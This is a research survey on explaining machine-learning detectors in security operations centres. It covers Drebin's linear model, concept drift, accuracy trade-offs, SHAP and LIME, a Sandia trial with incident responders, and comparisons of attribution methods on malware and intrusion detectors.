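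Newer data show the same decline, mostly as missed malware. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained a linear SVM on apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed about 5% of the malware from those years, 56% from 2016 and 2017, and 70% from 2018 to 2025. Its false-alarm rate fell from about 4% at first to 1.3% in the last period. Because false alarms don't increase as a detector of this kind ages, an analyst who reads only its alerts may notice nothing wrong. Explanations don't help either, because missed apps never get one. According to *LAMD* (2025), more training data from the old period improves detection of similar apps but not of those that have changed a lot.

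A large weight can also be a by-product of how researchers collected the data. An experiment in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets. A linear SVM with Drebin's features found 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, the SVM found only 84.6%. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was the address play.google.com, so the model had partly learned which market an app came from.

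The maintainer can find this fault by sorting the weights, but the analyst probably can't, because Drebin's report lists only what counted against an app. If an app from a Chinese market lacked the Google address, it would not get some of the negative points that count in an app's favor, and the report would not mention it.

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Drebin's first author, tested an extreme case of the same problem. It trained detectors on harmless apps from one source and malware from another. Drebin's F1 score was 0.899 on test apps from the same sources, but 0.082 when the two sources were swapped. Four opaque detectors did no better after the swap, scoring between 0.061 and 0.080. Readable weights did not protect Drebin from the artefact, although they make it easier to find. Maintainers of opaque models have to look for such faults indirectly.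 *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), for example, does this by fitting small decision trees to opaque malware classifiers, but the trees only approximate the classifiers.

Because Drebin's score is a sum, malware authors could also lower it by adding features typical of harmless apps or by renaming components that Drebin had learned to recognise, as Arp and colleagues acknowledged. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes one defence, which is to train the linear model to have more even weights, so that no small change to an app shifts the score by much. This weakens the explanation, because a short list of top features then accounts for less of the score.

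### How much of a sum a person can read

Even without that defence, a short list can leave out most of the score. Suppose an app contains 300 strings, five with weights of 0.5 and 295 with weights of 0.01. The five add up to 2.5 and the rest to 2.95, so a report with the top five features would be accurate but cover less than half of the score, while a report with all 300 would be longer than anyone would want to read.

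The model as a whole is harder to read. The apps in Haque's study produced 9.69 million different strings, which the researchers cut to 4,561 by dropping those that hardly varied between apps. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) found Drebin's features still competitive on newer apps, but warned that the set may be too large for production use. A much smaller set may be enough, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that came close to Drebin's performance with 471 of its features. A maintainer could review 471 weights in an afternoon, but not the full model's 545,000, although both models are linear and most surveys would count both as interpretable.

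### What a readable model costs in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. Android malware detection is a good test of this claim because researchers keep retesting linear models on it. The opaque competitors are usually neural networks or boosted trees. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Widely used programs for building them include LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost.

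The gap depends heavily on the features. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear SVM with five opaque models on a collection of 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. With features like Drebin's, and test apps from the same period as the training apps, the SVM had an F1 of 0.900 and the best opaque model, LightGBM, had 0.916. The gap was much larger with features recorded while the apps ran (0.769 against 0.852) and with features that describe which functions call which (0.862 against 0.921).

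A SOC that chose the linear model for the second kind of feature might still not get a readable model. Kamol and colleagues compressed domains, file paths and commands into a fixed number of slots, so unrelated strings can share a slot, and an analyst can learn very little from that slot's weight.

All these models did much worse on later apps. With features like Drebin's, the SVM's score fell to 0.439 and then 0.333 as the time gap grew, and LightGBM's fell to 0.403 and then 0.357.

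Haque's and Liu's teams also report false-alarm rates. The table's first two rows come from Haque's tests and the other three from Liu's. In Liu's tests, the detector learns each month from a fixed number of new, correctly labeled apps. Each pair gives the linear SVM first and the opaque model with the highest F1 second.

| Test apps | Best opaque model | F1 | Malware missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
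| Last months of 2013 and 2014, trained on the rest of those years | LightGBM | 0.950 / 0.975 | 4.8% / 1.7% | 4.1% / 2.7% |
| 2013, trained on 2012 | LightGBM | 0.820 / 0.860 | 26.7% / 22.4% | 0.60% / 0.33% |
| 2012–2018, 50 new labels a month | CatBoost | 0.877 / 0.904 | 16.9% / 14.7% | 0.61% / 0.33% |
| 2019–2021, 50 new labels a month | CatBoost | 0.634 / 0.838 | 48.8% / 25.7% | 0.29% / 0.14% |
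| 2019–2021, 400 new labels a month | Neural network | 0.741 / 0.858 | 34.7% / 21.5% | 0.43% / 0.31% |

A small difference in F1, like the one in the first row, can mean a lot of extra work. If 6% of the apps in a store are malicious, a share that Liu and colleagues cite from industry experts, then among 10,000 apps the linear model would raise about 384 false alarms and LightGBM about 253. The linear model would also miss 29 malicious apps, compared with 10 for LightGBM.

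The fourth row has the largest gap. The linear model missed nearly half of the malware from 2019 to 2021, while CatBoost missed about a quarter and raised half as many false alarms. A SOC that had to choose between these two would have to accept much more missed malware and twice as many false alarms to get readable reasons. But two other opaque models, a standard neural network (0.595) and a random forest (0.619), scored below the linear model on the same apps. With 400 labels a month instead of 50, the linear model scored about 0.11 higher, but someone has to examine 350 more apps a month to supply them.

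The gap disappears in other tests. Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, repeating this for four pairs of years. On one dataset, Drebin averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a neural network using the same features and 0.91 for the best detector. On the other, Drebin averaged 0.72 and tied for first place, while the neural network averaged 0.70 and two other opaque detectors averaged below 0.60. The detectors' ranking also changed from year to year, so a difference of 0.02 in a single test is weak evidence that one detector is better.

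The evidence on network intrusions is thinner. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports F1 scores, averaged over the types of traffic, of 0.97 for XGBoost, 0.95 for a random forest and 0.92 for an SVM on CICIDS2017, a public set of labelled network traffic. Only linear SVMs are readable, so this is weak evidence about how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model.

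*Dos and Don'ts* reports the opposite result, with a simple rule outperforming a complex detector. The detector, Kitsune, consists of several neural networks and computes 115 features for each network packet. The rule only counts packets in ten-second windows and raises an alarm when the count is unusual. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of an attack on household devices, while Kitsune detected 88.2%. The recorded traffic was probably too easy a test, since all harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. The result is therefore better evidence of a problem with the test than of the merits of packet counting, but nobody would have noticed that problem without the simple rule.

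These comparisons mostly involve linear models, and other interpretable models could do better or worse. A rule list can express combinations of features that a linear model misses, such as "if the app sends text messages and has no screen for writing them, flag it". *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) uses RIPPER, a program that learns such rules from examples, because analysts need to check why a file was assigned to a malware family. Short decision trees can express combinations too, but each extra condition makes a tree or a rule harder to read.

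An explainable boosting machine is also a sum, but it replaces each feature's single weight with a curve, so a moderate amount of traffic can count differently from a very large amount. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's, but this is a general claim, not a result on security data. The claim might hold for network traffic, where most features are quantities. Drebin's features are all zero or one, so each curve would have only two points, and the model would reduce to the kind of sum Drebin already uses unless it also included terms for pairs of features.

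## Sandia's trial of feature explanations with working analysts

Drebin's score is a sum of feature weights, so the weights show how much each feature contributed. Boosted trees have no such weights because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so explaining their decisions requires a post-hoc method such as SHAP. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories gave SHAP's output to working incident responders and logged whether they looked at it.

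### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

Suppose a detector gives a PDF file a score of 0.90. The file contains embedded JavaScript, which is program code that can run when someone opens the file, and it lacks the usual metadata, such as an author and a creation date. With neither fact known, the expected score is 0.10, the average over all files. With only the JavaScript known it is 0.50, with only the missing metadata known it is 0.20, and with both known it is 0.90. (These numbers are invented.)

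The credit for each fact depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over all the possible orders:

| Order | Credit for JavaScript | Credit for missing metadata |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Missing metadata first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.25** |

The two credits add up to 0.80, which is the distance from the average score of 0.10 to this file's 0.90. For a model with M features, the credit for feature i is:

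φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], over every set S of features that leaves out i

v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is always ½, which gives the averages in the table.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula gives each feature a single number and has three properties. First, the credits and the average score add up to the file's score. Second, a feature that never changes the expected score gets no credit. Third, if a change to the model makes a feature contribute more, whatever the other features are, that feature's credit does not fall.

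An analyst can still misread the 0.55 as the amount the score would drop if the file had no JavaScript. Because "unknown" in SHAP does not mean "absent", the 0.20 in the example is an average over files with and without JavaScript, not the score the same file would get without it. Drebin's weights do show how much a score would drop without a given feature.

The credits also don't show how features interact. Alone, the JavaScript adds 0.40 and the missing metadata adds 0.10, which would bring the score to only 0.60. The remaining 0.30 arises because the two occur together, and SHAP gives half of it to each. An analyst who knows that many harmless forms contain JavaScript would want to see this interaction. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) propose an extension of SHAP that reports interactions separately, but ten features have 45 pairs, which is a lot to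 read during triage.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Applied to Drebin, it would show the effect of missing features, which Drebin's own report leaves out. Suppose 60% of the training apps contain the address play.google.com, which has a weight of −0.4. For an app without the address, the SHAP value would be −0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.24, which counts against the app. An analyst could then notice that the model's score depended partly on which market the app came from.

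### Making it fast enough for trees

The formula uses every possible set of features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets. Ten features form 1,024 sets, thirty form over a billion, and the Sandia model had hundreds of features. For most models, programs therefore estimate the credits from a sample of sets.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree models, computes the credits exactly. For one set of known features, a file takes the branch that matches its value when the tree splits on a known feature. When the tree splits on an unknown feature, the file takes both branches, each weighted by the share of training files that went that way. TreeSHAP does this for all sets at once by tracking the share of sets that reaches each leaf, or end point, of the tree.

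For T trees with up to L leaves, a depth of D and M features, the amount of computation grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × M × 2^M. With 30 features and a depth of 6, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 900 million. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) lists several faster successors, including one for graphics processors, so computing time is rarely a reason to withhold these explanations from analysts.

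"Exact" refers to the arithmetic, and the result still depends on how the program fills in unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two options for TreeSHAP. One uses the proportions of training files at each split, as above, and the other substitutes values from a reference collection of files. The two give different credits whenever features are correlated, as they would be if PDFs with JavaScript usually lacked metadata. A software update that switched options could therefore change the order of the reasons a SOC sees, even with the same model and the same file.

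### Eleven analysts and 17 events

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, held in an established security team at a large company, where 11 analysts took turns as the main incident responder for a week. A model labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside office documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The analysts saw this label in their incident tracking system with other data about the alert, and decided whether to promote the alert to an "event" for deeper investigation.

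The new tool used TreeSHAP to show the ten features that most influenced the label. Red bars pointed right for features typical of malicious files, and green bars pointed left for features typical of benign ones. The team already had an older explanation display, so the trial compared the new explanations with the old ones and had no period without explanations.

The researchers added code that recorded clicks and cursor movements over the tool, and combined these records with existing logs of who had viewed each alert. They chose this method because it didn't interrupt anyone. They also sent the 11 analysts a 16-question survey about trust and satisfaction, and one completed it.

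The logs covered 36 days before the new tool arrived and 43 days after. In that time the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Analyst agreed with the model's label, where it gave one | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Average time that events with an opened explanation stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

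The times are not a useful measure of speed. Each average rests on only two events, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day. Events can also stay open while nobody is working on them. One from the earlier period, whose explanation was not opened, stayed open for 21 days. Nyre-Yu and colleagues warn against relying on the comparison.

The sample is also too small to show whether the new tool was more popular than the old one. Even if the new tool had a 50% chance of leading analysts to open the explanation in each event, there would be a 14% chance of at most two openings in eight events. The evidence that use was low overall is stronger. If the chance of an opening had been 50% in both periods, the probability of four or fewer openings in 17 events would be about 2.5%. Both calculations assume the events are independent, which they may not be, since one analyst could handle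 several.

The paper analyses only the promoted events, which are 0.6% of the alerts. Explanations might have helped analysts quickly dismiss false alarms among the other 2,817, but the published results don't show whether anyone opened an explanation for those alerts. The trial therefore provides more evidence about investigation than about triage.

The results also do not support a claim about accuracy, because the tables record whether analysts agreed with the model, and agreement is the same as accuracy only if the model is always right. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the tools did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, and later work repeats this, including *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026). Analysts also opened the new explanation in only two of the eight events promoted after it became available, so it had little chance to change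 their accuracy on those events.

The evidence on trust is even weaker. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same trial, states in its abstract that the tools increased trust, but only one analyst had answered the survey by then. The 2022 abstract states only that the tools were meant to increase trust.

### Why the analysts left the explanations closed

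Nyre-Yu and colleagues had assumed that understanding the model's rationale would help with triage, but concluded that this was "a false premise". The analysts needed to know whether a file was malicious, and the model's label was only one piece of evidence. They could also examine the file itself and use other displays that the company had developed from their feedback.

The model's rationale was even less useful for the kind of file that reached the analysts. The company's tools automatically blocked easily recognised malware, leaving the analysts with difficult files on which several accurate detectors often disagreed. Studying one detector's reasons is a slow way to settle such a disagreement. Nyre-Yu and colleagues add that analysts who follow the same steps for every alert, whatever its source, may work more consistently and with less bias.

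The tool was also inconvenient to reach. An analyst had to leave the incident tracking system, go to a separate program for scanning files and expand a menu. The researchers held a one-day training session to show where the tool was, but not everyone could attend, and some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the session.

The company should move the chart to the main screen if its location was the problem, but that would only add clutter if analysts have no use for the model's rationale. The trial can't show which is true, because the new chart never appeared on the main screen. A SOC could find out by showing it there for a random half of the alerts. At the rate in this trial, 79 days would supply about 1,400 alerts for each half.

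The content of the chart may have mattered too. One feature was named "pdf text keyword view", which could mean several things to someone who had not built the model. The chart also did not link feature values to the parts of the file that produced them. To check a red bar, the analyst had to open the PDF and search for the cause, which meant examining the file directly anyway.

The analysts already seemed to trust the model, although the researchers had expected sceptics whom an explanation might reassure. They agreed with it in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite label, and were still investigating the other. In an earlier experiment by the Sandia group, participants from outside security often agreed with the AI regardless of the explanation. Without independent verdicts on the files, nobody can tell whether the company's analysts relied on the model too much.

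### What the model maintainers wanted

Nyre-Yu and colleagues held hour-long interviews with three people who maintained the model or supported that work, because people in these roles were the ones who might question its reasoning. One had helped create the models and looked for files that represented new threats. Another also worked as an analyst and tried to make the model more usable for colleagues. The third trained, tested and deployed the models and updated them weekly or monthly.

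The model's maintainer first searched for wrong labels and borderline cases. The maintainer then had to establish whether each file was really malicious, which sometimes meant repeating the analyst's investigation. Finally, the maintainer decided whether adding the file to the training data would improve the model. The first and last steps do require knowing why the model gave a label. For example, if a harmless invoice scores highly because it contains an unusually sized image, the maintainer can look for other invoices with such images and add some to the training data.

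All three said that the tool lacked a confidence value, and that judging a label critically would be difficult without one. The ten bars could not replace it. If the ten features on display add 0.30 to the score and the hundreds of others subtract 0.25, the file is only 0.05 above the average score, but the chart looks alarming. SHAP's credits add up to the score, so the program could have shown the totals for and against using numbers it already had.

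The maintainers also described information that would put a single file in context: each feature's definition, its usual range of values, its importance across the whole model and the evidence in the file that had triggered it. They wanted to find similar files and to query many files at once. Some of this would also help analysts, especially the evidence and the similar files, but an analyst uses it to close one ticket, while a maintainer is looking for an error that recurs across hundreds of files.

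The interviews show interest in explanations, which is a much weaker result than successful use. Nobody measured whether the maintainers found more errors or built a better model with the tool. Many SOCs could not repeat the exercise, because their models come inside commercial products. This company also had such models, which its maintainers could not retrain.

The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' verdicts more than the model's, but the analysts tended to agree with the model. Suppose the model labels a malicious file benign and an analyst accepts the label without much checking. If the maintainer then adds the file to the training data as a confirmed benign example, the model learns its own mistake. An explanation could help prevent this only if the analyst or the maintainer examined it.

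### Larger tests and later deployments

Nyre-Yu and colleagues considered their own design partly responsible. They also wrote that no user studies had validated TreeSHAP, but Lundberg and colleagues had compared the credit it gives each feature with people's own explanations of simple models in 12 scenarios, and found that they matched. This shows that the division of credit seems reasonable to people, but not that it helps them make decisions.

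*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested the second question with 159 participants who knew the basics of explainable machine learning. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model was right to predict that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw ten predictions, first with the model's confidence score and the person's details, and then again with TreeSHAP's credits added.

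The students were right 59% of the time without the credits and 61% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. In another round, the credits did not meaningfully change how much mental effort the students reported. This is stronger evidence than Sandia's that the credits add little to a decision, because everyone saw them and the researchers knew the right answers. But the task had only five features and was unrelated to security. A student can take in five facts about a person without help, whereas an explanation might help more with a PDF that has hundreds of features.

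The students' written reflections fit what Sandia's maintainers said. The students cited the confidence score as evidence more often than anything except the person's details, and they typically adjusted it in their heads when a feature's credit seemed to point the wrong way. Sandia's analysts had no confidence value to adjust. Weerts and colleagues caution that raw confidence scores often differ from the true frequencies, so adding one to the chart could also mislead people.

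No later published trial appears to have tested feature attributions on live alerts in a SOC. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built SHAP and LIME into a tool for analysts who test software. The model predicted whether a Python file contained machine-learning code, and the tool highlighted the words that counted for or against. The researchers demonstrated the tool but did not formally evaluate it. Users liked having some explanation but found the highlighted words tedious to inspect, and SHAP and LIME sometimes contradicted each other. Some users expected the explanations to correct the model's mistakes automatically.

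One user did ask whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which occur in all sorts of Python programs. That is a good question, but only the model's developers could act on it. This fits what happened at Sandia, where the explanations were more useful to the people who could change the model.

The closest later deployment in a live SOC, described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, used a different kind of AI and a different kind of explanation. The researchers built a language-model assistant that looks up addresses and devices in the SOC's own systems and drafts a report for the ticket. The draft presents the evidence in the format analysts already used for manual work. During the deployment, the researchers added a screenshot of each page the assistant had consulted, so analysts could check a finding at a glance.

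Analysts used the assistant on real tickets for four months and reused its output in more than 90% of the closing reports for those tickets. The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time, but this estimate compares recorded times with the analysts' own guesses at how long manual work takes. They attribute the high reuse mainly to how easily analysts could verify the output. This is consistent with Sandia's diagnosis, since the assistant supplied the kind of evidence that Sandia's analysts had preferred to the model's rationale.

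However, the deployment does not prove that diagnosis, because participation was voluntary, the first users were experienced analysts, and no comparison group received the same reports without the screenshots. The 90% figure does not measure how many of the reports were correct, because an analyst who relied too much on the assistant would also have copied its output into the closing report.

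## Neural-network detectors and the explanations computed for them afterwards

The boosted trees in Sandia's trial split files on named features, even if analysts couldn't always interpret those features. A neural network first combines its inputs into unnamed intermediate quantities, so listing those quantities would explain very little. Methods for explaining networks instead estimate how much each original input mattered. Researchers have tested these methods on malware, source code, system logs and a university's network alerts, and the methods often produce different explanations for the same verdict.

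### Why a neural network is hard to explain

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) built a fairly small network that detects malicious PDF files. It uses 135 features of a file, such as the number of fonts and JavaScript elements. Each of the 200 units in the first layer multiplies all 135 features by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on a transformed sum. A second layer of 200 units does the same with the first layer's outputs, and a last step turns the second layer's outputs into a score. The two layers alone have 67,000 weights (135 × 200 + 200 × 200), whereas a linear model like Drebin's would need 135 for the same features.

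Anyone with access to the network can read all 67,000 numbers, but they don't correspond to anything an analyst would recognise. Training doesn't push units towards concepts that analysts use, so one unit might respond to files with JavaScript, few fonts and no title, and slightly to files with an unusual page size. The features also interact, as they do in boosted trees, so JavaScript has no fixed number of points.

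Other types of network add their own difficulties. A convolutional network detects short patterns, for example in an app's code, and combines them layer by layer, so a score is hard to trace back to one place. A recurrent network processes a sequence in order, so the effect of one instruction depends on everything before it. Warnecke and colleagues consider it impossible at present to decode the whole decision process adequately. The methods they tested explain one prediction at a time.

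### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME needs no access to the network's weights. To explain the score of one PDF file, it makes several hundred altered copies of the file's feature list, each with a random selection of features set to zero, and runs the network on every copy. It then looks for the linear model g that best reproduces the network's scores f, giving a higher weight π to copies that are close to the original. The best g has the smallest total error:

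Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², over all altered copies z

The features with the largest weights in g become the explanation. SHAP can use the same procedure for neural networks, with π set so that the fitted weights approximate its game-theoretic credits.

LIME assumes that the network behaves almost like a linear model near the file, and that the features act independently. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argue in *LEMNA* that security models often violate both assumptions. One of their examples is a recurrent network that finds where functions begin in a compiled program, which analysts need to know when they reverse-engineer malware. The bytes 55 89 e5 encode two instructions that commonly open a function. Each byte means little without its neighbours, so a method that scores the bytes independently can misrepresent how the network used them.

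LEMNA changes LIME's procedure in two ways. It fits several linear models instead of one, so that together they can follow a curved boundary between "malicious" and "harmless", and it takes the explanation from the one that fits best around the input. It also limits how much the weights β of neighbouring features may differ in total:

Σ |β(j) − β(j−1)| ≤ S

With a small S, neighbouring bytes get similar weights, so the explanation highlights a whole instruction sequence instead of a stray byte. The limit makes no sense for features in an arbitrary order, such as font counts and page sizes, so Guo and colleagues suggest raising S for them.

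The LEMNA paper reports that, in tests on the function finder and a PDF malware classifier, the method's explanations matched the networks' behaviour much better than those of existing methods. For one function, LEMNA highlighted the bytes of the two opening instructions, a pattern analysts already knew.

### Following the gradient

A program with access to the network's weights can calculate how much the score would change if a feature changed slightly. This rate of change is called the gradient, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. The gradient can miss important features, however, because a score that has reached its maximum no longer responds to small changes.

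Suppose the score depends on one feature x between 0 and 1. The score equals 2x up to x = 0.5, where it reaches its maximum of 1, and stays at 1 after that. For a file with x = 1, the gradient is zero, which suggests that the feature doesn't matter, although the score would be zero without it.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often all zeros, to the actual file. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1. Multiplying that average by the feature's change from 0 to 1 gives the feature a credit of 1, which is its full effect. As with SHAP, the credits add up to the difference between the file's score and the reference score.

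Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards from layer to layer and keeps the total constant. A related method, DeepLIFT, does the same with the difference between the score and a reference score.

### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP on four neural networks. These were the PDF detector, a network that uses Drebin's features, a convolutional network that reads the raw code of Android apps, and VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

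They first checked whether the choice of method mattered by comparing the ten features that each method ranked highest (50 for the raw app code). The lists differed considerably, and for VulDeePecker every method produced a different top ten.

Since nobody knows the true reasons for a network's score, the researchers measured faithfulness indirectly. They removed the features that an explanation method ranked highest, one after another, and recorded how quickly the network's score for its original verdict fell, a measure they call descriptive accuracy. The score falls faster when the explanation is good, so lower numbers are better in the table below.

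Sparsity is higher when a method gives most features almost no credit, so the analyst has less to read. Stability is how much the top features overlap when the same method explains the same input again. All figures are averages over the four networks.

| Method | Needs the weights | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
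| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them for security. Their advantage varied by detector. On VulDeePecker, LIME was about as accurate as integrated gradients (0.571 and 0.574). On the raw app code, integrated gradients and LRP scored about 0.50, while the other four methods scored between 0.86 and 0.98, meaning that removing the features those four identified barely affected the verdict.

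LEMNA did worse than LIME in descriptive accuracy and sparsity on all four networks, including the PDF detector, which the researchers modelled on the one in Guo's study. They wrote their own version of LEMNA, so part of the difference could come from the implementation. But grouping neighbouring features also makes LEMNA's explanations less sparse. For one malicious app, LEMNA assigned substantial relevance to 2,048 features, and LRP to only 14.

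LIME, SHAP and LEMNA have a serious stability problem. If an analyst reopened a ticket and computed the explanation again, on average about a third of the top features would be the same. The three other methods give the same result every time because they involve no random sampling, but that result is not necessarily right. On the raw app code, plain gradients were perfectly stable but highlighted features that mattered little to the verdict.

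Methods that rely on randomly altered copies can also fail to produce any explanation. If nearly all the copies get the same verdict as the original, the linear model has nothing to learn from. This often happens with harmless apps, because removing features rarely makes them look malicious. The researchers found that it could be enough for 5% of the copies to get the opposite verdict, but with Drebin's features, only 31% of the harmless apps reached that level. A maintainer who samples suppressed alerts to find out why a filter discarded them would often run into this problem.

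The accuracy test has two weaknesses. For two of the networks, it may favour integrated gradients because it removes features by setting them to zero, and that method often measures a feature's effect against the same zero. An app with its main features erased is also unlike any real app, and a network can behave oddly on such inputs.

Many SOCs couldn't follow the recommendation because vendors rarely share their networks' weights. To get around this, Warnecke and colleagues trained a substitute network on the original's verdicts and explained the substitute. About 70% of the top ten features matched those of the original for the Android network and about 55% for the PDF detector. That compares well with LIME, whose repeated runs agreed less than half the time on both, but several of the reasons an analyst sees would still apply to the substitute and not to the original.

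### A test on a SOC's own alerts

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used data closer to a SOC's daily work than public malware collections are. The data came from 60 days of alerts at the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, where people had labelled groups of alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained a recurrent network on an equal number of each, and it misclassified 15 of 4,000 test cases. Only a tiny fraction of the alerts in the SOC itself are important, so a smaller share of those the network labelled important would be labelled correctly.

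They then explained 2,000 of the network's decisions with four methods:

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (1 is perfect) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Change in the explanation for similar alerts (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| Analysts' five features found in the top five | 53% | 47% | 34% | 68% |

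For the first row, the researchers repeatedly replaced random sets of features with reference values and checked whether the change in the network's output matched the credit given to those features. Complexity is the entropy of the credits, which measures how widely they are spread. If the entropy was calculated with the natural logarithm, LIME's score of 3.03 corresponds to an even spread over about 21 features, and integrated gradients' score of 2.17 to an even spread over about nine.

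DeepLIFT performed best on every criterion except complexity. Integrated gradients, the most faithful method in Warnecke's comparison, was the least faithful here. Warnecke's team had left out DeepLIFT because it is closely related to integrated gradients, yet the two scored 0.76 and 0.18 for faithfulness. The studies used different networks, data and measures, and the choice of reference input may also have mattered. A SOC would therefore have to test the methods on its own model rather than adopt the best performer from a published comparison.

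For the last row, the SOC's analysts named five features they considered decisive, and DeepLIFT's top five included an average of 3.4 of them. Kalakoti and colleagues count this as evidence that the explanations are reliable, but agreement with analysts is different from faithfulness to the network. If the network had learned to rely on irrelevant features, a faithful explanation would list them and could score worse than an unfaithful one that listed the features analysts expect.

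The paper also reports the share of credit that went to the five features. For DeepLIFT, this share averaged 0.78, with a standard deviation of 25. Positive and negative credits can cancel out, and when the total is close to zero, dividing by it gives a meaningless result.

Some of the features would also be hard to use in a ticket. One of the analysts' five features is a label from another program that groups similar alerts and marks the unusual ones. An analyst who sees this label in an explanation learns that a second program marked the alert as unusual, but still needs to know why. No analyst in the study made a decision with the explanations, so the numbers don't show whether DeepLIFT would help with triage.

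### When two explanations disagree

MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a tool for software analysts that displayed SHAP and LIME explanations together, because the developers hoped that two methods would be more robust than one. But SHAP sometimes marked words in a Python file as strong signs of machine-learning code while LIME marked the same words as strong signs against it. Suh and colleagues call these contradictions their biggest challenge. They report that the contradictions confused users, and suspect that they could also make people distrust the model's output.

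Neither method has to be faulty for this to happen. Suppose a file contains the words "train" and "test", and the model gives it a score of 0.8 for machine learning. Without "train", the score is 0.6, and without "test" it is 0.2, perhaps because the file now looks like a railway timetable. Without either, it is 0.7. (These numbers are invented.)

SHAP averages the effect of "train" over both orders of adding the two words. If "train" comes first, it changes the score by −0.5 (from 0.7 to 0.2), and if it comes second, by +0.2 (from 0.6 to 0.8), so its credit is −0.15. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. If it gives almost no weight to the copy missing both words, its linear model assigns +0.2 to "train". Both numbers are correct because they measure different things, but the analyst sees the same word in two contradictory colours.

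In these informal demonstrations, having any explanation still made users more confident in using AI. This confidence is both a benefit and a risk when the explanations contradict each other, because at least one of them would mislead anyone who took it as the model's reason.

*SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem with other data. The researchers trained a recurrent network to find anomalies in system logs and used seven methods to explain one suspicious sequence of ten events. Three methods gave the most credit to the first event, a routine message about receiving a block of data, while others counted it as evidence against an anomaly. A security expert with more than ten years of experience thought this event shouldn't be a top reason and wanted to know each method's confidence in its ranking.

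A second expert, who looked at explanations for a PDF malware detector, would keep only the methods that ranked the average position of images as the top feature. An expert who chooses explanations this way will mostly see their own expectations confirmed, and will discard a faithful explanation if the detector works in an unexpected way. Bhusal and colleagues interviewed only one expert per case, so nobody knows how common this is.

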